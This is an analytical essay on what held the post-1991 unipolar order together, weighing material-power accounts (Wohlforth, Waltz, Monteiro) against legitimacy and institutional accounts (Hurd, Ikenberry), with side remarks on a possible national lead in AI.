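# Power or legitimacy: what holds a one-superpower order together, and which of them an AI lead would supply

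## What needs explaining about the order after 1991?

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States became the only great power. The modern state system had never had just one. It had four or more at a time before 1945, and two during the Cold War, each checking the other. Political scientists call the arrangement after 1991 unipolarity, and have disagreed since about what held it together. Some credit the size of the American lead in wealth and arms, which made opposition look hopeless, while others credit alliances, common rules and American self-restraint, which made the lead tolerable to other countries. The disagreement matters again now that one country might open a similar lead in artificial intelligence (AI), which could make that country more powerful without making others more willing to accept its lead.

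### The missing counter-alliance

The American lead was very large. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, put the American share of world output in 2006 at roughly a quarter and its share of world military spending at 46 percent. American military spending was only about 4 percent of national income, compared with nearly 10 percent in the peak Cold War years from 1950 to 1970. In 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined.

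Balance-of-power theory, the oldest explanation of how states keep order among themselves, implies that a lead like this should provoke resistance. No world government protects states from one another, a condition theorists call anarchy. A state therefore cannot stake its survival on another state's promises, and it has to watch how much power the others hold. The strongest state is best placed to dominate the others, so weaker states should balance against it by building arms or alliances. They could instead bandwagon, or side with it, but then they would be at its mercy if it turned on them. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), gives the usual list of rulers who sought dominance and provoked other states into resisting: Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV and Napoleon in France, and Wilhelm II and Hitler in Germany.

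After 1991 no such coalition formed. In *America Unrivaled*, G. John Ikenberry (2002) called the missing alliance "the dog that has not yet barked". NATO and the alliance between the United States and Japan had both reaffirmed and deepened their ties, he noted, although the enemy that had brought them together was gone. Russian and Chinese leaders complained about American dominance whenever they met, but they signed no formal alliance and mobilised no forces together. Ikenberry quotes Michael Mastanduno's observation that many governments in Europe and Asia worried less that the United States was too powerful than that it might drift away. Meanwhile, America's economic lead was widening. Between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 27 percent, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent.

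One objection to the puzzle is that it depends on what counts as "balancing". Ikenberry noted that a military pact is no remedy for the spread of American films or the strength of American firms, so governments with those complaints had no reason to form one. Some scholars also count diplomatic and institutional obstruction, or "soft balancing", as an early form of balancing. But even Waltz accepted that states were slow to respond with arms and alliances, where the theory's prediction is clearest.

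### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Writers on the period have used "unipolarity", "hegemony" and "empire" almost interchangeably. Ikenberry and colleagues use "unipolarity" only for the distribution of material capabilities among states. They define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get what they want, and that also excels in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and the competence of its institutions. A system is unipolar when exactly one state meets both conditions. The European Union around 2000 had about the population and economic weight of the United States, but it fell short of being a pole because it could not project military power across the world or pursue a single foreign policy.

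The number of poles today depends partly on how power is measured. *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) measures advanced military capability and finds that the American share has fallen, but that the United States is still by far the most powerful state.

Hegemony is a political relationship in which one state's leadership shapes how other states behave abroad. A state can have the most power without leading, as a sole superpower would if it withdrew from world affairs. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) uses a stricter definition, reserving the word for a state able to control the external behaviour of all the others, which the United States never was. The looser definition fits the years after 1991 better, because the United States led many states without controlling them.

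Empire goes further again, because subject peoples in an empire lose their legal independence. Robert Jervis, whom Monteiro quotes, made the point that unipolarity presupposes many legally equal states and that an empire denies exactly this. (The word has a looser use too. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, applied it to an inclusive order built around one state's economy and institutions, while denying that the American order rested on coercive domination.)

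Under these definitions, the period after 1991 has no good precedent. Rome was an empire. Napoleon's France dominated continental Europe but could not match the British navy. The United States had by far the largest economy in the late 1940s, but the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Eurasia.

Another reason to keep the words apart is that a definition of "unipolarity" that included leadership or consent would assume an answer to the question of what held the order together. The narrow definition leaves open whether others followed the United States because they had to, because they benefited, or because they thought it right.

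### Three meanings of "stability"

Scholars often ask whether unipolarity is "stable", but they define the word differently and so talk past one another. Monteiro traces its history from 1964, when Waltz defined the stability of an international system by its durability and by the peacefulness of adjustment within it. By 1979 Waltz had kept only durability, and in 1993 he wrote that combining the two had been a mistake. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, returned to the 1964 definition and argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Monteiro stopped using the word, which seems sensible.

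An order can last without being peaceful. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's total time at war. Wohlforth's claim holds up better than it might seem, because he was thinking mainly of rivalry among the major powers, and none of the four wars pitted major powers against each other. War between great powers was impossible by definition, because there was only one. But a reader who took "stable" to mean "peaceful" would have badly misunderstood the 1990s and 2000s.

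The third meaning, that other states comply willingly, matters most for the dispute between power and legitimacy, and it can't be inferred from durability or peace. An order could last for decades without any fighting while every subordinate government waited for a chance to overturn it. Until something changed, it would look from outside much like an order that everyone accepted.

### A prediction without a date

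Waltz thought there was little to explain. He predicted that "balances disrupted will one day be restored" and regarded unipolarity as the least durable arrangement. He argued that dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad and wear themselves out. Even if the leader behaves with moderation, weaker states will worry about how it will behave later, so good conduct only delays the return of a balance.

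Waltz thought a new balance was delayed because the end of the Cold War left only one great power. Earlier great wars had left several, which could balance one another. This time, others would have to grow first. His candidates were the European Union (or a German-led coalition), China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia. He doubted that Europe would become united enough politically to matter. He expected the change to come from Asia, where China's economy, growing at 7 to 9 percent a year, would double every eight to ten years.

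Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when a balance would form. He thought structural theory describes the pressures on states and leaves their responses to be explained by other means, a limitation he considered common to all social science. That is fair, but years without a balance cannot refute a forecast that one will form "one day". Waltz loosened the forecast further by allowing that states may bandwagon instead, that many are too weak to do anything else, and that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thought the United States had done in Europe. Each concession is reasonable, but together they mean that very little that could happen in any given decade would count as evidence against him.

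Waltz's more specific forecasts were easier to check and less accurate. In 1993 he wrote of NATO that its days were not numbered "but its years are". Seven years later the alliance was taking in new members, and Waltz said it had survived because the United States wanted it to. That explanation may well be right, but he gave it after the event.

A prediction with no date can still be tested by comparison. If the distribution of power drives balancing, then balancing should increase as rivals gain on the leader, and the leader's behavior should do little more than speed it up or slow it down. This test requires knowing what else might be keeping other states from balancing.

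### Fear, self-interest and belief

Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a calculation that obeying serves one's own interests, and a belief that the rule is rightful and ought to be obeyed. Hurd calls this belief legitimacy, whether or not the rule is just.

To take an everyday example, a girl may come home by nine because her parents will otherwise keep her in for a week, because she earns pocket money for being punctual, or because she thinks her parents are entitled to set the hour. Parents usually try to instil the last of these, a belief in their legitimacy, and it keeps working when nobody is checking. Obedience from fear needs constant supervision and breeds resentment. Obedience from self-interest needs less supervision but lasts only as long as the reward does. Legitimacy takes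 more time and effort to establish, but obedience is then easier to maintain.

Hurd uses borders as an international example. The line between Iran and Iraq shifted in the 1970s and 1980s with the balance of forces on either side, as one would expect of a border held by fear. The border between the United States and Canada was secure when Hurd was writing, but Canadian deterrence cannot be the reason, because no conceivable Canadian defence programme could stop an American invasion.

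Self-interest might explain why states respect a weak neighbour's border. Hurd himself lists possible reasons: conquest may bring little profit in a modern economy, voters may punish it, trade would suffer, and a reputation for keeping rules is worth having. He replies that self-interested states would constantly recalculate whether to respect borders, whereas foreign ministries almost never consider the question. This reply has some force but isn't decisive, because people also stop calculating when the answer has long been obvious. No method of identifying motives is strictly compelling, as Hurd concedes, because obedience looks the same from outside whatever its cause.

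In the border case, the strong state accepts and obeys a rule. The order after 1991 raises the question of whether weaker states regarded the strongest state's leading role as rightful. Legitimacy in this wider sense covers both the belief that a rule ought to be accepted and the belief that a state's leadership ought to be accepted.

The rival explanations of why no counter-alliance formed differ in the motives they attribute to other states. Wohlforth's material account cites fear and self-interest, because no state could hope to win a contest with the United States and many gained from the security it provided. An account based on legitimacy alone would hold that other states followed because they believed American leadership was rightful. Liberal institutionalism, which Ikenberry defends, combines self-interest and belief. He describes orders held together by coercion, by a minimal overlap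 of interests, and by institutions that bind the leader and give others a say, and he places the American order mostly in the last group. Weaker states cannot form a counter-alliance under coercion, whereas they could where institutions restrain the leader, but have less reason to.

### Where the explanations part

These accounts all imply the same calm as long as a state has both a large lead and a habit of restraint. They imply different outcomes if it loses one and keeps the other.

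Suppose the United States remains as strong as ever but ignores its allies' objections and the institutions it helped to found. On the material account, not much should change. Other states will complain, but balancing will be no easier than before, and Monteiro quotes Wohlforth as saying that second-tier states have reason to bandwagon while the costs of balancing "remain prohibitive". On Ikenberry's account, the incentive to resist should rise, and allies should start to distance themselves from Washington even if they cannot match it. If belief in the order's legitimacy did much to hold it together, the change should show first in small ways, with governments that used to cooperate unasked now needing payment or threats.

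Wohlforth thought the main danger to unipolarity was that the United States would fail to stay involved in the world. If it stops protecting its allies, they lose a benefit, so the material account also implies that they will look elsewhere. The two explanations can be separated cleanly only when the United States abandons restraint but keeps protecting its allies, and governments seldom drop one without the other.

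The accounts also differ on what should happen if the restraint stays and the lead shrinks. On the material account, balancing should begin once rivals are strong enough, however considerate the leader has been. Waltz would agree; he and Wohlforth differ mainly over how long this takes. On the institutional account, the order should outlast the lead for some time because, in Ikenberry's view, an order with real limits on the leader reflects the distribution of power less closely. But Ikenberry also wrote that the American security system "can only be sustained by dominant military capabilities", so he predicts only a delay of unknown length, which is open to some of the same complaint as Waltz's undated prediction. Belief in the order should keep states in line longest of all, but only those that had come to hold it, since a government that had obeyed out of fear would leave as soon as it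 could.

The 1990s are little help in choosing between the accounts, because the United States had an enormous lead and, at least in its allies' eyes, showed great restraint. Every account therefore explains the absence of a counter-alliance equally well. The first months of the George W. Bush administration in 2001 were more informative, because the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court while its lead was intact.

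## How could the size of the lead keep order by itself?

Wohlforth gave the material explanation its best-known form in 1999 and developed it three years later in a chapter of *America Unrivaled*, the volume Ikenberry edited. He thought it unsurprising that no counter-alliance had formed, because alliances against a dominant state are always hard to organise and the American lead was big enough to make one hopeless. To isolate the effect of power, he analysed the world of 2002 as if only the amount and location of each state's power had changed since the eighteenth century. He therefore ignored nuclear weapons, globalisation, democracy and international institutions, which other scholars had offered as reasons for the calm. Leaving them out made his task harder, since most of them would discourage balancing. If he could explain the lack of balancing without them, the size and location of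 American power would be a sufficient explanation, though not necessarily the true one.

### Why states put off balancing

Wohlforth's main example is Napoleonic France. He asks readers to imagine a debate in London in May 1811 about why no effective alliance against France existed. Five coalitions had fought the French and failed, each time because one or more members went over to the enemy or kept out of its way. Napoleon had refused Britain's offer of a peace under which both sides would keep what they held. He ruled Spain, Italy, the Low Countries and much of Germany directly, and Austria and Prussia were his satellites. Russia was the only empire besides Britain that could still choose to resist, and it was helping France against Britain.

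Russia undermined Britain, the only ally it could have had, partly because safety from a dominant state is a collective good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to secure it. If Britain beat Napoleon, Russia would be safer too, without losing a soldier. Each state therefore prefers to let others do the fighting, which economists call free riding, and too little is done to resist the dominant state. States also worry most about their neighbours, because armies are hard to send far. Russia, for example, had ambitions in the neighbouring Ottoman Empire, which Britain opposed. Finally, allies give up some independence, and they give up more against a stronger enemy because the alliance has to be tighter.

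A sixth coalition eventually beat Napoleon. Wohlforth attributes this partly to the French invasion of Russia, which strengthened the anti-French party at the tsar's court, but mainly to the discovery, in Russia and Spain, that France was weaker than it had looked. The other powers then joined because they expected to win. This is a fair reading, but the example also suggests that the leader's conduct mattered a good deal. Other states had already formed five coalitions against France, and although all five failed, Napoleon kept giving them reasons to try again. He finally attacked the one great power that was collaborating with him. Wohlforth's account was meant to work without considering the leader's behaviour, yet he himself thinks French hegemony might have lasted for decades had France been somewhat stronger "and, perhaps, less reckless".

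### The unipolar threshold

Free riding and local quarrels make balancing slow and patchy, but they don't rule it out. Wohlforth also claims that every system has a unipolar threshold, a concentration of power in the strongest state beyond which balancing would demand too much for other states to attempt it. Below the threshold, the leader's growth alarms other states and gives them a reason to combine. Above it, further growth steadies the system because it makes balancing even more hopeless. Governments stop preparing for a contest they can't win and seek the best terms they can get from the leader.

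By his figures, the United States in 2002 had 43 percent of the economic output of the world's seven strongest states (the others were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan). It also had 40 percent of their high-technology production, half of their spending on research and development, 55 percent of their defence spending and 80 percent of their military research. Yet it devoted only 3 to 4 percent of its economy to the armed forces. These figures are out of date, but they show what a threshold might mean in practice.

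Wohlforth did not calculate where the threshold lies, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. If the other six states all joined a counter-alliance, they would have 57 percent of the group's output and the leader would have 43 percent. The leader can use everything it has, whereas the allies waste some of their resources through duplication, distrust and the need to guard against one another. To draw level, the allies must turn at least 43/57 of their combined resources, or about 75 percent, into usable power. More generally, if the leader holds a share *s* of the total, the allies need to use *s*/(1 − *s*) of what they have.

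| Leader's share of the total | Share of their resources the allies must turn into usable power |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 55% | 122% (impossible) |

Measured by defence spending, which was split 55 to 45 against it, the alliance would have failed even with perfect coordination. Measured by output, it could in principle have succeeded, but only if its six governments, with their old grudges and separate armies, had wasted less than a quarter of their joint resources.

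The table also explains how Napoleon could dominate Europe with a much smaller share than the Americans had. A leader with 30 percent is past the threshold if its opponents can use less than 43 percent of their combined resources, and for several years Napoleon's opponents could barely cooperate.

These calculations overstate the likely strength of an opposing alliance because they assume that everyone joins, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which were American allies. China and Russia together spent $67 billion on defence in 2000, while the United States spent $281 billion, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reprinted by Wohlforth. They would have had to more than quadruple their combined spending to match it.

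The defence figures also overstate the American lead, because countries choose how much to spend on defence. In 1999 the United States spent 3 percent of its output on defence, Germany 1.5 percent and Japan about 1 percent. Had Germany and Japan matched the American rate, they and Britain, France and Russia would together have spent nearly $300 billion, against an American budget of $275 billion. The 55 percent share therefore depended on two rich allies choosing to stay lightly armed, which they could do while the United States protected them. Washington could have raised its own spending in reply, as it had during the Cold War. In a long arms race, shares of output would matter more than the budgets of any one year, and the demand on the alliance would be closer to the 75 percent figure.

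This arithmetic leaves out a good deal. An alliance may not need to match the leader, because states that fight near home need less than an enemy who has to cross an ocean, and a modest nuclear force can deter a much larger one. Annual spending also reflects little of the ships and aircraft a country already owns, or of how much cheaper soldiers are in China than in America.

The most important omission is that the share of their strength that states pool can change, because frightened governments cooperate more closely than irritated ones. An overbearing leader might push its rivals from pooling 50 percent of their strength to pooling 80, while a considerate one might keep them at 30. If the leader has less than half of the total strength, its behaviour therefore helps decide whether a counter-alliance is feasible. Size alone rules one out only when the leader has more than half, and the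 United States had less than half on output, the measure that counts for most in the long run.

The concept of a threshold also has a logical weakness. Wohlforth writes of being past it, "This is what it means to call a system 'unipolar.'" On that definition, the claim that no state balances in a unipolar system can't be wrong, because a serious counter-alliance would show that the system had not been unipolar. If "unipolar" means only that one state is a great power, evidence could refute the claim. But then someone has to say where the threshold lies before anyone tries to cross it, and Wohlforth gives no figure. He says that it varies with the number of states in a system and their location.

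### Five features of the American lead

Wohlforth lists five features of American power that, in his view, put it well past the threshold. One is its size relative to its competitors, by which the United States was more capable than any European great power of the previous three centuries, including Napoleon's France. Another is that the United States led in every important kind of power at once. Earlier leading states tended to be great naval and commercial powers or great land powers, never both, so an opponent could hope to exploit the weakness.

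The American lead was also already in place. In earlier contests the counter-alliance was defending the existing order against a state trying to overturn it. After 1991 American involvement in Europe, the Middle East and Asia was the existing order, and anyone who wanted a balance would have to do the overturning. People find it hard to combine against a settled arrangement, even one that few of them would have chosen, because so many plans already depend on it. (Russia might have disputed the word "settled", as Wohlforth concedes, since the United States was then moving into parts of Central Europe and Asia that Moscow had once controlled.)

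The remaining two features are geographical. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, and states fear a distant power less than one next door. The other major powers are all in or around Eurasia, close to one another. If Japan rearmed to become independent of Washington, China would be the first country to take alarm. If China rearmed, Japan and India would be likely to do the same or to move closer to the United States. An attempt to balance the leader would set off balancing among neighbours long before it constrained the leader. For this reason Wohlforth thinks the threshold is lower today than it was in Europe. He adds that the United States could sustain unipolarity even if it were in Eurasia, though with less to spare.

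Distance is probably the weakest item on the list. The United States had troops and bases in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Persian Gulf, so American power was already close to many states. If they were not alarmed, the oceans can't be the whole reason. It is more convincing that the other powers were close to one another, at least in Asia. But in western Europe, France and Germany no longer feared each other enough by 2002 for local rivalry to stop them from combining against anyone.

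Despite the size of the lead, many experts thought it was already ending. Wohlforth argued that they had raised the standard for unipolarity. Samuel Huntington, for example, held that a truly unipolar state could resolve every important international issue alone. Wohlforth objected that nobody had asked this of earlier great powers. The European powers failed to get their way in the Balkans in the nineteenth century and remained great powers, and the United States lost in Vietnam but remained a superpower. Memories of the early Cold War also misled people, because the two superpowers together were further ahead of everyone else around 1950 than the United States alone was in 2000.

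The number of small states had also grown enormously, and many could now defend their own territory. That limits what even a very strong state can impose on them. But Wohlforth thinks it also prolongs unipolarity, because each major power has more capable neighbours to worry about and less attention to spare for the leader.

As evidence that nobody was balancing, he points to the military budgets of the late 1990s, which were low by historical standards and in most cases falling as a share of output. China is an exception in his own table, where its defence spending rises from an estimated $15 billion in 1996 to $23 billion in 2000. The 2000 figure was still only a twelfth of US spending, so the increase hardly refutes him. But it fits Waltz's expectation that the challenge would come from Asia at least as well as it fits the idea that rivals had given up.

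Wohlforth granted that liberal and institutional theories could explain the calm since 1990 as well as his own did. He thought a real test would come if the United States brought its forces home. If he was right, Asia in particular would then become much more competitive, and Japan and China might start an arms race.

### Dominance as a source of legitimacy

Liberal writers such as Ikenberry generally argue that restraint and shared institutions make a strong state's leadership acceptable, and that this acceptance makes the leadership last. Wohlforth argues instead that the more obvious a state's dominance is, the more easily it can present its leadership as rightful. All dominant states try to do this, because states are equal in law but very unequal in power, and a dominant state has to reconcile its position with what he calls "the useful fiction of state equality".

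Wohlforth's reason is that states compete for status as well as safety, and each likes to emphasise whatever it does best. If the leader has a great navy but a small army, a country with a large army will insist that armies matter most and deny that the leader has any claim to a special role. If the leader is ahead in everything, such arguments persuade nobody, and other states find it easier to accept its role as legitimate. On his account, a complete lead therefore makes resistance harder and also removes a reason for thinking that the leader doesn't deserve its place.

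The idea is plausible, but he gives it only a paragraph and cites no case or survey, and the years before he wrote don't obviously support it. The American lead widened through the 1990s, and complaints about it grew. Ikenberry reports that the air campaign in Kosovo in 1999 sharpened European fears of unchecked American power, that some European diplomats had begun to speak of a "hyperpower", and that the Oxford Union debated that May whether the United States was a rogue state (the motion lost). States can complain and still follow, so this evidence is only suggestive, but acceptance doesn't seem to have risen as the lead grew.

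Wohlforth may also be describing resignation. Hurd's three reasons for obeying are fear, self-interest and belief. A government that stops arguing because it would lose is acting on fear or self-interest, and it need not believe that the leader has a right to lead. Resignation can turn into belief over time, since people often come to accept as proper what they have long been unable to change. While the lead lasts, it is hard to know how often this happens among governments.

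Whether a lead produces acceptance by itself matters most for a state that gains its lead quickly. If Wohlforth is right, other states should accept the lead once it is clear and complete enough. The liberal writers' view implies that they will accept it only if the leader also accepts limits, and that a sudden lead might make them more anxious for those limits.

### Other leaders, other centuries

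If there is a threshold, states far ahead of their rivals should face fewer hostile alliances than states only slightly ahead. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found something close to this, but only at sea. Within Europe, states often combined against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. In the wider maritime system, they combined against the leading sea power much less often and were more likely to ally with it. The more concentrated naval power was, the fewer and smaller the hostile coalitions.

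The last finding is good evidence for Wohlforth because it links the size of the lead directly to the amount of balancing. But Levy and Thompson attribute the contrast between land and sea powers to what the leaders wanted. Sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so other states have less to fear from them. This makes the leader's aims as important as its strength. Their explanation also leaves some doubt about the American case, since the United States was the leading sea power but also stationed large armies on other continents. Levy and Thompson think it is not puzzling that no alliance formed against it, because balance-of-power theory was only valid for Europe and perhaps a few other self-contained continental systems.

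Scholars built balance-of-power theory to explain Europe, so Europe is a poor place to test it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) therefore assembled eight studies of other systems, most of them much older, in *The Balance of Power in World History*. They include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors wanted to know whether states that threatened to dominate usually provoked balancing, and whether balanced systems were the normal condition of international politics. They concluded that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, reached a similar conclusion in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the political science blog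 Duck of Minerva. He wrote that the combined evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory, though there was a case for keeping a weak one.

This counts against the idea that balances always return. It supports Wohlforth less clearly, and as one of the book's editors he was not a neutral judge. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin swallowed up their rivals and became empires. These cases show that balancing can fail, but they don't show that a leader can stay on top for long while leaving the others independent, as the United States was doing. East Asia is a closer parallel, because China stood far above neighbours that mostly remained separate states and sent it tribute. But it raises the same question that scholars ask about the United States, which is whether the other states went along because the leader was strong or because they thought its primacy was proper.

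In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Fiammenghi tries to reconcile the view that power provokes balancing with the view that enough power prevents it. He plots a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its power relative to other states. As relative power grows, security rises, then falls, then rises again.

A weak state becomes safer with every increase in strength, because it is a more useful ally and a harder target. Once its alliance is strong enough to deter any attacker, its partners gain little from its further growth and start to worry about its control over them. Some of them leave, which encourages the state's enemies, and neutral countries join the other side for fear of facing the winner alone. Fiammenghi calls this turning point the security threshold. Past it, more power makes the state less safe, until no combination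 of others could defeat it. He calls this second turning point the absolute security threshold and connects it with Wohlforth's argument. Beyond it, the others can only bandwagon, and the leader's security rises with its power again.

German history illustrates the range in which a state becomes less secure as it grows stronger. In 1887, when Bismarck was chancellor, Germany was at the centre of a network of pacts that kept it safe. By 1908 it was much stronger but less secure.

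Fiammenghi also uses Napoleon as an example, but reads the case differently from Wohlforth. Many small states sided with France, but he argues that its survival depended far more on what Austria, Britain and Russia did. In 1807 France was the strongest power in Europe and its security was increasingly at risk, which puts it on the falling stretch of the curve. Wohlforth thinks France was past the unipolar threshold for some years around 1811. Both believe in a threshold, yet they disagree about Napoleonic France even with two centuries of hindsight. A government trying to judge whether it had just crossed the threshold would have much less evidence.

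The curve implies that a state is in danger in the middle stretch, when it is strong enough to frighten others but not strong enough to make resistance pointless. The United States largely skipped this stretch because it became the only great power when its rival collapsed. That fits Fiammenghi's remark that balancing fails when a state rises too fast for others to organise. He also considers whether a rising state could avoid balancing by providing benefits to its opponents. In that case the middle stretch need not be so dangerous, but the leader would be relying on the benefits it provides as well as on its size.

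### Can an order be lasting without being peaceful?

Wohlforth argues, in a passage Monteiro quotes, that unipolarity should be peaceful as well as durable, for two reasons. No other state can challenge the United States for leadership, which removes a major cause of past wars. The United States also has the means and the motive to calm local conflicts and discourage arms races among the other major powers.

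Monteiro objects that this leaves plenty of room for other wars, and by his count the United States was at war for thirteen of twenty-two years. He divides the other states into major and minor powers. Major powers can't match the unipole's reach but could plausibly avoid defeat if it attacked them. They include every other state with nuclear weapons, from China and Russia to North Korea. Minor powers couldn't plausibly avoid defeat. In all four wars he counts, the United States fought a minor power.

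In his theory, the kinds of war that occur in a unipolar world depend on how the unipole treats the existing order, meaning territorial borders, political alignments and the distribution of power. Under a strategy of defensive dominance, the unipole tries to preserve all three. This brings it into conflict with any state that wants to change them, and a minor power in that position has no second great power to turn to for protection. The 1991 Gulf War fits this pattern, since Iraq had seized Kuwait and the United States reversed the conquest. Under offensive dominance, the unipole tries to change at least one of the three in its own favour, and the states that would lose by the change may resist. The overthrow of the Iraqi government in 2003 looks like an example.

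The third strategy is disengagement, in which the unipole lets others alter the order as they please. The unipole then fights less, but other states, with nobody to restrain or protect them, are more likely to fight one another. The choice of strategy therefore determines who fights, but in Monteiro's view none of the three brings peace. He expects a new unipole to begin with some form of dominance and perhaps to disengage later. He admits that he can't test the part about disengagement, because the United States had never tried it, and that twenty years is too short to test the rest properly.

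In a published reply, Wohlforth (2012) called the article brilliant but rejected its main conclusion. He wrote that unipolarity is "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He argued that every system of independent states has some war, so the only sensible question is whether one kind has less than another. He listed several measures: the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war in a given year, military spending relative to output, and the chance that a given person dies in organised violence. He said the years after 1990 were the most peaceful by all of these measures since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

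Monteiro had used other measures, including the percentage of years that great powers spend at war. Wohlforth objected that, with only one great power left, this percentage was a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He has a point. Suppose one country fights for ten years without a break. If it is one of five great powers, they have spent 10 of their 50 combined years at war, or 20 percent. If it is the only great power, the figure is 100 percent, although the amount of fighting is the same.

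His own figures show that the period was peaceful, but not that unipolarity made it so, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about the causes. The figures also end a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By Monteiro's classification, that war set a major power against a minor one. Wohlforth had already conceded in his reply that his original argument for a unipolar peace did not cover such wars, because it dealt only with conflict among the major powers.

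The two also disagreed about how far the structure of the system was to blame for American wars. Wohlforth pointed out that the campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. Both began as wars between states but soon became struggles inside a state whose recognised government accepted American help. A theory about relations between states does little to explain such struggles. He thought unipolarity had permitted these interventions without requiring them, so the United States could learn to avoid such wars, as it had for a time after Vietnam. Monteiro expected the fighting to continue as long as American power remained preponderant.

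Wohlforth also conceded that unipolarity gives good reasons to expect no rival for leadership and no counter-alliance, but doesn't fully explain why the other major powers fought one another so little. To explain that, a theory has to include at least the leader's decision to provide security in the regions that matter most, and a state with the same lead could have decided not to.

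## How could alliances, rules and restraint do the work?

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) studies how leading states decided what to do with their power after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and uses the result to explain why the American order outlived the Cold War. He argues that the winner can dominate other states by using its strength to get its way in every dispute, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they support willingly.

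Weaker states have reason to fear that the leading state will dominate or abandon them. A government that expects either will guard against it by arming or looking for other allies, which makes it harder for the leader to get anything done. Ikenberry's solution is a bargain in which the leader practises what he calls strategic restraint, accepting limits on how it uses its power and giving other states a voice in its decisions. In return, they accept its leadership and the rules it prefers.

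Ikenberry likens the result to a constitution. Under a constitution, a party that wins an election cannot turn the army on the losers or tax them into ruin, so the losers can accept defeat and wait for the next vote. Constitutions in this sense "limit the returns to power", because winning once doesn't secure power permanently. He accepts that such limits are never as certain between countries as within one.

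### A bargain in two periods

Weaker states have clear reasons to want this. The leader's motive is less obvious, since it gives up things it could have taken. Ikenberry offers two reasons. First, ruling by threats and payments takes a lot of effort, because the leader has to keep watching, bargaining and punishing. Second, leads fade, and rules that a state writes at its peak may go on favouring it afterwards, so it can give up some gains now in return for an advantage later.

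Some invented figures show how the two reasons work together. Suppose a leader can coerce the others into giving it 80 now but only 50 later, when it is weaker, spending 20 each time to do so. Under agreed rules, it would get 60 in both periods and spend 5 each time to maintain them.

| | First period | Second period | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 90 |
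| Agreed rules | 60 − 5 = 55 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 110 |

Restraint leaves the leader 5 worse off in the first period and 25 better off in the second. This result depends on the leader losing enough by enforcing its will. If it lost less than 10 each time it coerced, it would do better to coerce. The result also depends on the leader's decline. A leader that could take 80 in both periods would keep 120 by coercion, and the rules would beat that only if it lost more than 25 each time it coerced. Ikenberry makes much the same argument without numbers. A leader that expects to stay on top has little reason to save for later, so anything that makes coercion easier or a lead more durable weakens the case for restraint.

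The rules also have to survive the leader's decline. If they collapsed after the first period and the leader went back to coercion, it would end up with 55 + 30 = 85, slightly less than if it had never tried them. With these figures, the rules need only a one-in-five chance of lasting to be worth trying, but a leader who thought that institutions simply follow power would put that chance at zero.

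If there is 100 to divide in each of two periods, coercion leaves the weaker states 20 and then 50, while the rules leave them 40 both times. Under the rules they get 80 in total instead of 70, and they get more of it early, which matters to a country rebuilding after a war. But they would be better off without the rules in the second period, as the leader would be in the first, so each side has to trust the other not to back out when it would gain by doing so. This is a commitment problem, which arises because it is hard for a state to make others believe a promise that it is, or will be, strong enough to break.

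Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) sets out when such a bargain should be possible. Weaker states will offer more for restraint if the leader could do them serious harm and if they believe its promises. Ikenberry remarks that few governments would offer anything for a promise of restraint from Chad, for example. The leader will offer more if it cares a lot about what the others do and thinks they can keep their word.

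Ikenberry uses these conditions to explain why, after 1945, the United States joined its European allies in a single organisation, NATO, but signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others in Asia. It wanted more from the Europeans, whom it hoped to unite into a democratic barrier against communism. In Asia its advantage was greater and it wanted simpler things, chiefly military bases. Victor Cha, whose work Ikenberry cites, adds that separate treaties made it easier to hold back anticommunist allies who might drag the United States into a war. On either explanation, Washington accepted limits where doing so helped it get something it wanted.

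### Making the promise believable

Alliances are the most important device for making restraint credible. The historian Paul Schroeder, on whom Ikenberry draws, found that governments often joined alliances mainly to control their partners, rather than to pool strength against an enemy. According to an old saying, NATO existed to keep "the Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in". West Germany rearmed inside NATO, where its neighbours could watch it, and the American troops in Europe made it harder for Washington to abandon its allies.

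Shared decision rules give allies a regular say, though seldom an equal one. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give the United States and other large shareholders more votes. The United States also has a veto in the UN Security Council and supreme command of NATO's combined forces. Ikenberry expects any leading state to try to hold others to precise obligations while keeping its own loose with vetoes and opt-out clauses. He also expects it to promise often only to consult, which leaves it free to do as it likes after listening. Consultation still lets allies hear about a policy early and argue against it.

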